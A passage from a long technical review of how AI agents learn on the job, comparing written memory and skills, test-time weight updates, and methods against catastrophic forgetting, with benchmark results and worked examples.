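A lesson passes if three out of four tasks support it, but narrowly fails if only two out of three do. A weakness of the check is that the agent can't see the advice during these trials, so they test whether the predicted effect occurs, not whether the advice helps the agent succeed.

Zhao and colleagues ran five rounds of the same tasks on two benchmarks, WebArena-Lite (using websites) and ALFWorld (simulated household chores). With GPT-5-mini, StepLearn averaged 59.9% on the websites and 84.0% on the chores. The best rival memory system scored 55.6% and 71.3%, and the agent without memory scored 46.5% and 21.6%. Repeating the tasks helped little with this model. On the chores, StepLearn scored 85.1% in the first round and stayed between 81% and 86% afterwards. The agent had not seen any of the tasks before that first round, so it must have benefited from earlier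 steps, from lessons learned on other chores, or from other parts of the harness.

When Zhao and colleagues switched off the safeguards that demote or delete unhelpful lessons, the average success rate on the chores fell from 84.0% to 76.4%. Without the safeguards, success dropped from 81.3% in the fourth round to 67.9% in the fifth, so a memory can work well for hundreds of tasks and then start to do harm.

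### A frozen agent that received the answers

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) reports one of the largest gains for a frozen model. All three authors work for The Memory Company and tested its product. Their agent serves customers of a simulated bank, played by another model, and has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. It attempted 97 tasks in four rounds, with each round covering every task once.

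Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of its attempts with ordinary retrieval from the documents, and in 17.0% when it also had a memory. Of the 84 tasks the agent never solved without memory, it solved 22 at least once with memory.

These figures come from a version of the experiment with unusually helpful feedback. After each failure, the agent received a verified sequence of actions that would have solved the task, along with a comparison to what it had done. It turned this into a rule such as "when this situation arises, then do this", and later faced the same task again. In a second version, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. Its success rate then rose to 10.3%, or 1.6 times the baseline, and it solved 5 of the 84 tasks. Most of the gain in the first version therefore depended on being given the right answer. Businesses sometimes have such answers, for instance when a supervisor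 corrects a draft, but an agent working alone does not.

The agent failed all four attempts at 62 of the 84 tasks, even though it received the correct solution after the first attempt. When it passed a task, it passed the same task on the next attempt only 65% of the time. Part of the difficulty is that knowing the rules isn't enough to solve the tasks. In earlier tests on this benchmark, the best models solved only about 40% of the tasks even with the essential documents in their context.

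Tablan and colleagues argue that their agent's memory does more than store answers. The simulated customers behave differently each time, so the agent has to recognise when a rule applies, and a different model could use the same rules. This is a fair point, because the agent was learning procedures for particular situations and could carry them out under some variation.

### Skills that models write for themselves

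The clearest comparison of what people and models can put into writing comes from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested the "skills" that coding agents load for particular tasks. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness, skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smaller in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), which appear more often in training data. In these fields at least, people could write down a good part of an expert's knowledge in a form that a frozen model could use.

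Models did much worse when they wrote the skills themselves. In three of the combinations, Li and colleagues had the agent write skills for a task before attempting it, and its pass rate fell by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with having no skills. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports an average loss of 1.3 points in an earlier round of the benchmark. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, or writing them took effort away from the task, or the skills stated wrong information with confidence. Because these agents had no experience of the task to draw on, the experiment shows only that a model gains nothing by writing down what it already believes. It didn't test what a model could learn from attempting the task first.

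*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that. A model saw one example of a task and wrote a skill for it, in some cases after practising. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used the skill on several versions of the task, such as different court forms to fill in. It solved 10.2% without a skill, 27.3% to 31.1% with model-written skills, and 74.5% with human-written ones. The middle range covers four methods of writing skills, each averaged over six models. The benchmark favoured the human skills because it kept only tasks that the agent usually failed without a skill and could solve with the human one.

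The model-written skills worked about as well on new versions of a task as on the version the writer had seen, so they were not memorised answers. But they left out essential steps, and they helped much more with some kinds of work than others. On office tasks, skills that models had revised after practice raised Sonnet's score from zero to 53.5%. On a small group of tasks that included tidying up files, the same method lowered its score from 16.7% to 4.2%.

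A skill seems to need outside feedback to keep improving. Zhong and colleagues let Sonnet revise its office skills over four rounds. Its success rate rose briefly and then fell sharply when it relied only on its own judgement, but rose through the fourth round when it could question a teacher that had seen the human-written skills. This was one model on one group of tasks, though. Across all the models and tasks, with fewer rounds, models with a teacher did slightly worse than those that revised alone.

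With enough scored practice, models can write skills as good as people's. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent studied how a skill performed in trials, tried up to four new versions and submitted each to a separate reviewer. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, GPT-6 Luna passed 55.9% with these skills and 56.4% with human-written ones. The pass rate rose to 60.7% when the agent had also improved its own procedure for writing skills. Each skill served a single kind of task, and an automatic test scored every trial.

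### Whether stronger models get more from notes

In the Slay the Spire test, memory files helped Claude Fable 5 three times as much as Opus 4.8, which suggests that stronger models benefit more from memory. Fable also reached the game's final act three times as often. Anthropic didn't report the scores or the number of games, so the gains from memory could have been 15 points for Fable and 5 for Opus, or 3 and 1.

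One explanation is that a stronger player gets further, sees more of the game and so has better lessons to write down. The same memory system would then become more valuable with each new model, which would support the view of Amodei and the LessWrong essayist. Another is that writing and using notes is a skill that training puts into the weights. In that case, Opus 4.8 could fill its files for years without learning to use them as well as Fable does, and only more training would close the gap. Both may be true. Giving Fable's notes to Opus would help separate the two explanations by showing how much of Fable's advantage comes from the text of the notes.

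Tablan and colleagues made a swap of this kind in their simulated bank. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of its attempts when it read rules that the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 had collected. With its own rules, it reached only 24% even in its last round. Mistral with Sonnet's rules also did better than Sonnet without any memory, which succeeded in 24.8% of its attempts. Sonnet had received corrections for these same tasks, which makes the test easier than a new game of cards. Still, the result means someone with an older frozen model could improve it with notes from a newer one.

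Other results don't show a simple link between a model's strength and how much it gains from written skills. All the models in SkillsBench read the same human-written skills. In one harness, GLM 5.1 gained 25.7 points, the stronger GPT-5.5 gained 15.8, and the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained 4.1. Opus 4.7 gained 11.1 points in that harness but 18.2 in Claude Code, so the ability to use notes depends on the harness as well as the weights. Stronger models also didn't reliably write better skills in SkillLearnBench, where skills written by Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both led to about 31% success on average.

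*SCLATE* (2026) tested ten combinations of harness and memory across ten models over 30 simulated workdays. Every combination with memory beat the same harness without it, but no memory system was best for every model. One model looked up rules from earlier sessions even without a memory system, using a tool that the other models rarely used. Habits like this probably come from training, which suggests that a model's weights limit what it can do with its notes.

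### How far the lessons carry

Notes show general skill only if they help with tasks they don't describe. The AppWorld and ALFWorld results are partial evidence of this, since notes from some tasks helped with others in the same apps or the same kind of household. CLIN's lessons raised its first-try scores by 13 points on new tasks and 4 points in new environments, though all of them were within one simulated laboratory.

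The results on the banking tasks were less encouraging. When the agent first tried the later tasks, its memory already held lessons from most of the earlier ones. Even so, Mistral solved only 9 of the 97 tasks on the first attempt, compared with 6 without memory, a difference well within chance. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task depends on its own rule. That may be right, but corrections from 97 tasks still had not made the agent noticeably better at banking.

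Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, tested whether agents could reuse what they learned from earlier tasks by controlling what the tasks had in common. In a "compositional" sequence, parts of earlier solutions are useful later. An agent might write a function that reads dates, then need it to sort a log. A "naive" sequence is not arranged to have this overlap. The researchers compared several memory designs on coding, research and reasoning tasks, including one of their own that filters out unreliable experiences. The designs differed clearly in how well they learned on compositional sequences. On naive sequences and held-out tasks, the gains were often small, and memory sometimes made the agents worse. In coding, the best accuracy was 66.7% on a compositional sequence and 44.5% on a naive one, though the sequences may also differ in difficulty.

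*ContinualSkillBench* has 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields, arranged so that skills can be reused. Working through them in order generally helped, but how much varied widely by model and field.

There is strong evidence that written memory can hold facts. It can also hold procedures, if the next task is similar and something reliable, such as a test, a correction or a human expert, has shown which ones work. SkillsBench counts against the broadest form of Patel's argument, because written instructions let frozen models do specialised work they had mostly failed at before. But people wrote those instructions, and each covered a particular kind of task. None of these experiments shows that an agent's own notes make it generally better at debugging, banking or research, and the gains were small or absent in the tests that came closest.

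## What do weight updates at test time teach a model?

A note helps a frozen model only if the model can already do what the note describes. Test-time training changes the weights, so it might teach the kind of skill that Patel thinks notes can't teach. What the model learns depends on the exercise it trains on and on whether anyone keeps the weight change afterwards.

### From rotated photographs to grid puzzles

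In test-time training, a program turns an input into a training exercise with a known answer. Gradient descent adjusts some of the weights so that the model does better on the exercise, and the model then answers the real question. Afterwards the program either restores the old weights or keeps the new ones for the next input.

*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used this procedure to recognise objects in photographs degraded by noise, blur or fog. The method rotated each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the network to predict the rotation. The rotation and recognition tasks shared the network's early layers, so training on rotation also adapted the layers used for recognition. The network took ten training steps on a photograph, named the object and then discarded the weight changes.

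Another version updated its weights once per photograph and kept every change, and it often did much better. On streams of 50,000 damaged photographs, its accuracy was still rising at the end. But the network was adapting to one kind of damage, not learning to recognise new objects. Sun and colleagues think it also benefited from being free to forget features that suited the photographs it was originally trained on. A model that many people use for different things can't forget features so freely.

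The training exercise has to suit the task. On video frames, test-time training raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% but did not improve it on aeroplanes, probably because a photographed aeroplane has no obvious right way up.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) applied the procedure to language models and a harder kind of problem. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A puzzle with three pairs yields three exercises. In each exercise, the model predicts the second grid of one pair, using the other two pairs as examples. Reordering the pairs, flipping the grids and swapping their colours produces more exercises, up to 250 per puzzle. The researchers trained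 a new adapter on these exercises, used it to answer the puzzle and removed it before the next one.

This training, combined with a vote over answers to flipped and rotated versions of the puzzle, raised an 8-billion-weight model's score from 18.3% to 47.1%. People average 60.2%. The model had the same example pairs in its context before training, so having them there was not enough for it to apply their rules reliably.

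When Akyürek and colleagues trained one adapter for all the puzzles instead of separate ones, a smaller model solved 24% fewer puzzles. But sharing an adapter helped on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of mostly verbal reasoning tasks. For instance, practice at ordering five objects also helped with ordering three. What a model learns at test time can therefore carry over, but only between tasks that have something in common. Test-time training also lowered accuracy at evaluating logical expressions, from 85.7% to 80.4%.

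Recent work shows how much a network can learn from a single puzzle. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, studied two small networks built for these puzzles. For a puzzle with three example pairs, their largest training budget used 1,001 versions of the puzzle and showed each pair about 100 times per version:

3 × 1,001 × 100 = 300,300 presentations.

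One of the networks, with 18 million weights, solved 35.5% of the puzzles without any earlier training and 40.0% with the best pre-training, so nearly everything it needed for those puzzles came from updates at test time. More computation at test time helped in every comparison, but for this network it raised the chip time for a 400-puzzle test from at most 18 hours to more than 190. Both networks reset to the same starting point before each puzzle, so neither carried over what it had learned from earlier ones.

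### Updates that compress the context

Some designs build the updates into the model's normal way of reading. As the model reads, it adjusts a subset of its weights, often called fast weights, to store what the text contains. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) introduced TTT layers, in which the memory is itself a small network, either a single matrix or two layers. For each token, a TTT layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q, much as attention does. It trains the memory to produce the value from the key, and then applies the memory to the query:

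W ← W − η · ∂L(f(k; W), v)/∂W

output = f(q; W)

Here f is the small network, W is its weights, and L measures how far its output is from v. Ordinary training, before release, sets the starting value of W and how fast W changes.

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, apply a similar rule to models that already exist. They use one matrix in some of the model's ordinary layers as the fast weights and process the text in chunks of 512 or 1,024 tokens. The layer first handles a whole chunk with the current W. Then it updates W for the next chunk:

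W ← W + η Σ vₜzₜᵀ

In this rule, zₜ is the list of numbers that represents token t inside the layer. In the simplest version, vₜ is the list that represents token t+1.

Suppose a chunk of a project's documentation contains the word "tests" followed by "nox", the name of an unusual test command. Let "tests" have z = (1, 0), let "nox" have v = (0, 2), and let η = 0.1. The update adds a matrix with 0.2 in the bottom-left corner and zeros elsewhere. When "tests" appears again in a later chunk with the same z, this matrix shifts the layer's output by (0, 0.2). The score for "nox" as the next word rises by 0 × 0 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, while the score for a word represented by (2, 0) does not change. An update that trained the layer to reproduce "tests", as earlier designs effectively did, would not help it predict "nox".

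With many tokens, the shift at a later token n is η Σ vₜ(zₜ·zₙ), the same kind of sum that linked attention to gradient descent in the house-price example. So the updated matrix works roughly like attention, but it stays the same size however much text the model has read. All the associations share that matrix, and similar ones can interfere with each other.

*Titans (2025)*, from Google, adds a separate memory network beside a main network that uses attention over a limited stretch of text. Unexpected inputs change the memory most, and the model measures surprise by the size of the training gradient. *Titans Revisited (2025)* found the results hard to reproduce because Google's researchers had released no code and left several design choices unclear.

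*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for and against compressed context. Its model attends only to the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes one training step to better predict the text it has just read, so a 128,000-token text produces about 128 updates. The updates change only part of each layer in the last quarter of the model. Each of these layers also has a second block that stays fixed at test time to protect knowledge from pre-training.

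Updating an ordinary model in this way helped very little in a small trial. Tandon and colleagues therefore trained the starting weights to suit such updates. During pre-training, the model's weights were updated on each text as they would be at test time, and an outer training procedure adjusted the starting weights to improve the predictions after each update. The resulting 3-billion-weight model predicted long texts slightly better than a comparable model with full attention and processed 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast.

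The model with updates remembered details poorly, however. When the researchers hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens of text, it found the passkey 6% of the time, while the model with full attention found it 99% of the time. After reading a repository, a model with updates might write code in the project's style but forget a detail such as an unusual test command.

Its predictions were also already better in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so part of its advantage didn't come from learning from the text. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights were better at the beginning of a text because they didn't also have to suit everything that might come later.

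Feng and colleagues avoided the loss of detail by keeping full attention and adding weight updates at test time. After the same extra training, a 4-billion-weight model with updates scored 78.7% on a set of long-context tests at 64,000 tokens, while the version without them scored 74.3%. At 128,000 tokens, the scores were 77.0% and 74.8%.

*ATLAS (2025)*, a later design by some of the researchers behind Titans, uses the term "test time memorization" instead of test-time training, because typically no skill carries over once the memory is cleared. The term seems right for this whole group of designs. They may let a model read much longer texts with little compute, which would help Amodei's case, but a user who starts a new session gets the same model as before.

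### Practice on one hard problem

Weight updates can do more when the model has a problem to practise on and a program that scores its attempts. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (*Learning to Discover at Test Time*, 2026) gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b a single scientific or engineering problem and trained an adapter on that problem alone. Their method, TTT-Discover, runs 50 rounds of 512 attempts, or 25,600 in all. In each round, the model makes 64 attempts to improve on each of eight earlier solutions. When choosing the eight, the method favours solutions with high scores, but also those that the model has rarely tried to improve.

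Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score. TTT-Discover needs only one excellent answer, so it weights each attempt by an exponential of its reward r:

advantage = e^(βr) / (average of e^(βr) in the group) − 1

Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and β = 2. Their advantages are −0.99, −0.94, −0.53 and +2.46, so training makes only the best attempt more likely. With GRPO they would be −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so the second-best attempt would also become more likely. TTT-Discover adjusts β during training and, like GRPO, penalises drifting too far from the original model.

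In January 2026, the results on most of the problems were better than any earlier result:

| Problem | Best earlier result | TTT-Discover | New record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (upper bound, lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380876 | Yes |
| First autocorrelation inequality (upper bound, lower is better) | 1.50314 | 1.50287 | Yes |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (lower bound, higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9591 | No |
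| Packing 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.635983 | 2.635983 | Tie |
| TriMul, a chip program used in protein folding (microseconds on an H100) | 1,371 | 1,161 | Yes |
| MLA-Decode, a chip program used in language models (microseconds, three machines) | 1,654–1,689 | 1,669–1,706 | No |
| Fishing-net programming contest (points) | 566,997 | 567,062 | Yes |
| Production-planning contest (points) | 848,373,282 | 848,414,228 | Yes |
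| Removing noise from blood-cell data (score out of 1) | 0.64 | 0.71 | Yes |

A run costs about $500. Some of the margins are tiny, and training does not account for all of the gains. On the Erdős problem, sampling 25,600 answers from the frozen model gave 0.380906, which beat the old record. A frozen model in an evolutionary search program scored 0.70 on the cell data.

The TriMul problem shows more clearly what the weight updates added. With neither training nor reuse of earlier solutions, the best program took 5,352 microseconds. Reuse alone cut this to 2,061, training alone to 5,274, and the two together to 1,203. (The table's 1,161 comes from the contest's official timing.) Training barely helped on its own, but adding it to reuse cut the time by a further 42%. The training objective also mattered, because ordinary training on the average reward reached only 1,986. Each figure is for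 the best program from a run, so luck plays some part.

So the model improved at the problem while working on it, and went well beyond what the same number of attempts had achieved with frozen weights. The lasting result is mainly the solution. The TriMul program, which anyone can now run without the model that wrote it, also set records on three other kinds of chip, although the training had timed it only on the H100. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the trained model as merely a means to the solution, and they designed the training to solve one problem, not to carry over to others.

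The method also needs a score that rises gradually as attempts improve. In the 100-issue repository, a repair usually either passes or fails its tests, so, as with GRPO, the model learns nothing if every attempt fails. AlphaProof addressed this problem by generating easier versions of a hard theorem and practising on those first. Most office work has neither a precise score nor a ready supply of easier versions of a task.

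### Updates during a long task

*No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tries to stop agents from repeating failed actions in long tasks that have no running score. Its method, Agentic Test-Time Training (aTTT), gives each task its own adapter. Every five steps, it trains the adapter to predict recent text from the task, which can be the agent's latest message, the environment's latest response or a summary of the agent's progress. The training uses no reward to indicate whether the text describes good work.

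That is dangerous because the agent writes or influences its own training data. Suppose an agent holding a bar of soap is equally likely to carry it to the bin or put it back on the counter, and chooses the counter. If each update on the text describing that choice doubles the odds of repeating it, then after five updates the odds are 32 to 1, and the agent will put the soap back 97% of the time. Each repetition also supplies more such text for the next update.

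The remedy in aTTT is to give repeated phrases less weight in training. If f is the number of times that a three-token phrase around a token has already appeared in training text for this task, the token's weight is

w = max(0.05, 1/(1 + f)).

A token in a phrase that has appeared four times counts for a fifth as much as one in a new phrase. If the agent repeats its usual sentence but mentions a cupboard it hasn't opened before, the mention of that cupboard still counts in full. Wang and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far each adapter moved the model's predictions from the original ones. In failed tasks, the divergence rose above 2.0 without the correction and stayed below 0.5 with it.

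In one household task, an agent had to put two bars of soap in a bin. The frozen agent spent steps 9 to 50 picking the bars up and putting them down, and never went to the bin. With aTTT, the agent took the same first eight steps, then walked to the bin and finished in 14 steps.

On the 140 household tasks in ALFWorld, aTTT raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, from 50.7% to 55.7%. Without the correction for repetition, the success rate was 53.1%. On SWE-bench Lite, where agents repair real software bugs, aTTT raised the success rate of a version with 27 billion weights from 57.8% to 62.7%. The household runs took 1.9 times as long as with a frozen model, and the updates needed extra chips.

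Wang and colleagues conclude that aTTT mainly preserves abilities the model already has, and their evidence supports this. A 4-billion-weight model that could rarely do the household tasks improved only from 1.9% to 4.8%. The 27-billion-weight model seldom got stuck on those tasks and gained nothing there, but it did improve on the longer software repairs. The updates also mostly changed actions on which the original model was nearly undecided.

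In this experiment, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 54.3% of the time when its progress summaries trained the adapter, and 49.3% when it received them as notes in its context. Wang and colleagues think newer observations crowded out the notes in longer tasks. The result slightly favours weight updates, but it comes from one model and one way of presenting the notes. The system resets the adapter when the task ends.

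### Better prediction without recall

Keeping the updated weights may not be enough to turn these methods into lasting memory. The updates improve the prediction of text, which researchers often measure by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that predicts a fact better can also state it.

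One experiment used invented access codes that no model could have seen. For each code, the model took one training step on a sentence containing it, then the sentence was removed and the model was asked for the code. In three models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion weights, the loss on the correct answer fell by about 0.5 to 0.7. But no model gave a correct code in any of its 48 attempts, whether the question was direct, reworded or delayed.

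These results are consistent because an update can make the right answer more likely and still leave it less likely than a wrong one. A fall of 0.67 in the loss nearly doubles a probability, since e^0.67 is about 1.95. If the right word goes from 1% to 2% while a wrong word stays at 40%, the model still writes the wrong word.

A stronger update taught the smallest model to give 35 of the 48 codes when asked directly, but it also cut the share of unrelated checks the model passed from 97.9% to 9.7%. Searching stored text found the fact all 48 times in the easy version of the test, but never ranked it first when the store also contained decoy sentences. Such search failures don't damage the rest of the model.

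Song and colleagues used a deliberately simple update, and a model like Tandon's, whose starting weights were trained for such updates, might do better. But the experiment shows why measuring lower perplexity can't replace testing memory. Song and colleagues also reviewed 24 papers on test-time training and related kinds of memory, and found that most did not test whether a model could later use a fact or preference it had encountered once.

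### What is left after the reset

As researchers normally use them, none of these methods lastingly improves a model's skills. The designs that compress context clear their fast weights when a new text begins, and aTTT discards its adapter after every task. TTT-Discover leaves behind a solution, which an agent could save to its files and reuse without changing its weights.

Of these kinds of weight updates, practice with a checkable score seems the most likely to produce lasting skill, if any of them can, because the model learned to do something it could not do before with the same number of attempts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues mention earlier research in which reinforcement learning on a single mathematics problem also improved a model's results on other problems from the same collection. If saved, an adapter trained to write one fast chip program might therefore help with the next one,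 but they did not test this.

Keeping weight updates from one input to the next has worked in narrow settings. Besides the damaged photographs, Tandon and colleagues describe a robot that improved much more when its network was not reset between images. In both cases, each new input closely resembled the last. A coding agent that kept its adapter would go from fixing a date parser to fixing a network fault to speeding up a database query, and every update would change weights that its earlier repairs had relied on.

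## Can weights be updated repeatedly without forgetting?

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to other numbers, then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it forgot the first. An agent that keeps updating its weights risks the same loss each time it learns a new repair. A network with only two weights can show how this happens and what the usual remedies do.

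### Two tasks and two weights

The network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In task A the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2, which the weights (1, 1) give. In task B the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 3, but the same weights give 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input. The second input is 0, so w₂ stays at 1 while w₁ rises to 3. The weights (3, 1) solve task B but give 4 on task A.

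The weights (3, −1) solve both tasks, so the tasks don't conflict. Training on B didn't find these weights because nothing in B's data depends on w₂.

A training step on B changes the answer to A in proportion to the overlap between their inputs, measured by the dot product, which here is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. If B's input had been (1, −1), the dot product would have been 0, and no amount of training on B would have changed the answer to A.

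### Replaying old data

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with new ones. Suppose the network with weights (3, 1) trains on A and B in turn, with a learning rate of 0.5. A step on A moves the weights to (2, 0), a step on B moves them to (2.5, 0), and another step on A moves them to (2.25, −0.25). Each further round closes a quarter of the remaining distance to the weights (3, −1), which fit both A and B.

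Replay works, but it requires keeping the old data. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that the amount of stored data grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Language models also go through several kinds of training before release, so developers have to decide how much of each to replay. Someone who has only downloaded the weights may not have the original data. Replay can also retrain the model on facts that are no longer true.

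### Protecting the important weights

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which needs no old examples during later training. After task A, it records each weight's value θ*ᵢ and an estimate Fᵢ of its importance. Training on task B then minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the ordinary loss on B, and λ sets how strongly to protect A. Fᵢ measures the importance of weight i to A. It is the average squared rate at which the log-probability of A's answers changes with that weight. The penalty pulls the weights back towards their old values, and pulls harder on those with a larger Fᵢ.

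In the two-weight network, both weights matter equally to A, so F₁ = F₂ = 1. With λ = 1 and a loss of half the squared error, training on B ends at (2, 1). The network outputs 3 on A and 2 on B, so both answers are off by 1. A larger λ would reduce the error on A but increase the error on B. No value of λ leads to (3, −1), because the penalty holds w₂ at 1 and B's error does not depend on w₂.

EWC fails here because it treats the weights separately. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) presents both the simplified Fisher information matrix that EWC uses and the full matrix, which also records how weights act together. In this example, the full matrix would show that A depends only on the sum of the weights, so the penalty would become (λ/2)(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² and training on B would reach (3, −1). But the full matrix for a model with 7 billion weights has 4.9 × 10¹⁹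 entries, far too many to store.

EWC does better in larger networks, where many settings of the weights solve a new task and one of them is likely to be close to the solution for the old task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on up to ten Atari games in sequence, counting human-level play at each game as 1 point. With ordinary training the total never reached 1, because learning each new game made the network forget the last. With EWC the network learned to play several games, though other parts of the system also helped, including a short-term replay store for each game, a few game-specific weights and a component that recognised which game it was playing.

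### Changing fewer weights

An adapter is a trained correction added to the original weights, which stay frozen. In the example, the original weights are (1, 1) and the correction for task B is (2, 0). The network still outputs 4 on task A while the adapter is on, but the old answer returns when it is off. So an adapter makes forgetting reversible but doesn't prevent it. The system also needs a way to determine when to switch the adapter on. This is easy if each customer has a separate adapter, though serving them all adds cost. It is harder if one agent moves between kinds of work all day.

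Jessy Lin, who later co-founded Engram, worked on a more selective approach at Meta. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced part of one layer in a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots. For each token, the model looks up only 32 slots in each of four sets. To learn a new fact, the method changes only the slots that this fact uses heavily and ordinary text seldom uses. It ranks slot i by

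score = (slot i's share of lookups for the new fact) × log((N + 1)/(nᵢ + 1))

where N is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample and nᵢ is how many of them use the slot. With 1,000 batches, a slot that receives 1% of the lookups and appears in 9 batches scores 0.046. A slot that receives 5% but appears in 999 batches scores 0.00005. The second slot probably does something general, such as helping with grammar, so the method leaves it alone.

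The two-weight network has no spare weight for task B. If it had a third input that was 1 in task B and 0 in task A, with a starting weight of 0, raising only that weight to 2 would solve B without affecting A.

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, using 64 paraphrases of each, and then tested it on a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA adapters and 11% with the sparse method, which learned the new facts at least as well. Part of the sparse method's advantage came from a simpler training procedure that didn't help the other two. The forgetting returned when every slot that a fact used was changed, so selecting which slots to change matters as well as having the memory layer.

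This is good evidence that a model can learn many separate facts. It is weaker evidence about skills, which may not fit into a few hundred slots. The memory could also fill up. At 500 slots per fact, learning 1,000 facts could change up to half of the million slots, although many facts probably share some. The original model had its memory layer from the start of training, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to existing models and again finds minimal forgetting, while full fine-tuning learned little and badly damaged the model's arithmetic reasoning.

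### Training on the model's own answers

Old abilities might also survive an update to every weight if the model's behaviour changes as little as possible. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this by comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model dozens of times, with different settings, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained some copies to imitate supplied answers and others with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They left out GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

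Six tests of general ability then measured how much each copy of the model had lost. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and barely changed the old scores. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new skill only by lowering the old ones, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp drop.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far training moves the model's answers on the new task. They measure this with the KL divergence between the original model's probabilities π₀ and the new model's π:

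KL = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y))

The sum runs over the possible answers y. In one experiment, a network is shown a handwritten digit, and if the digit is even, any even answer counts as correct. Suppose the original network gives "4" a probability of 60%, "2" 20% and "7" 20%. One trained version gives 75%, 24% and 1%. Another gives 1%, 98% and 1%. Both are right 99% of the time, but the first has a divergence of 0.43 and the second 2.74. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first kind of solution because it samples answers the model already gives and makes the good ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match the labels it is given, which could be "2" every time.

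In the digit experiment, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and in the language models it explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues then chose labels for supervised fine-tuning that kept the divergence as low as possible, and the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Staying close to the original behaviour therefore seems to be what protects old abilities, whichever algorithm is used. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers still forgot less than supervised fine-tuning, which counts against other researchers' suggestion that the advantage comes from also learning from wrong answers.

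Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but many jobs offer only examples of good work. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues adapted context distillation to such jobs. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees an expert's answer to each question. Another copy, the student, writes its own answer without seeing the expert's. At each word of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student learns from text it wrote itself. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, because training became unstable when the two were identical.

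The table shows a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's accuracy on each new skill, followed by its average score on six tests of older abilities. "Repair" means training the fine-tuned model to match the answers it originally gave to general questions, which is a form of replay that doesn't need the original data.

| Training | Chemistry questions (new / old) | Tool use (new / old) | Medical questions (new / old) |
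|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then repair | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Forgetting can vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. After supervised fine-tuning on chemistry, the model's score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 35.3, while its score on one set of common-sense questions rose slightly. With self-distillation, the instruction-following score was 66.8, so some forgetting remained.

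One model then learned all three skills in sequence. With self-distillation, it kept the earlier skills as it learned the later ones, but with supervised fine-tuning, each skill began to decline as soon as training moved to the next. Self-distillation also worked for new facts. After training on articles about natural disasters in 2025, the model correctly answered 98% of indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning.

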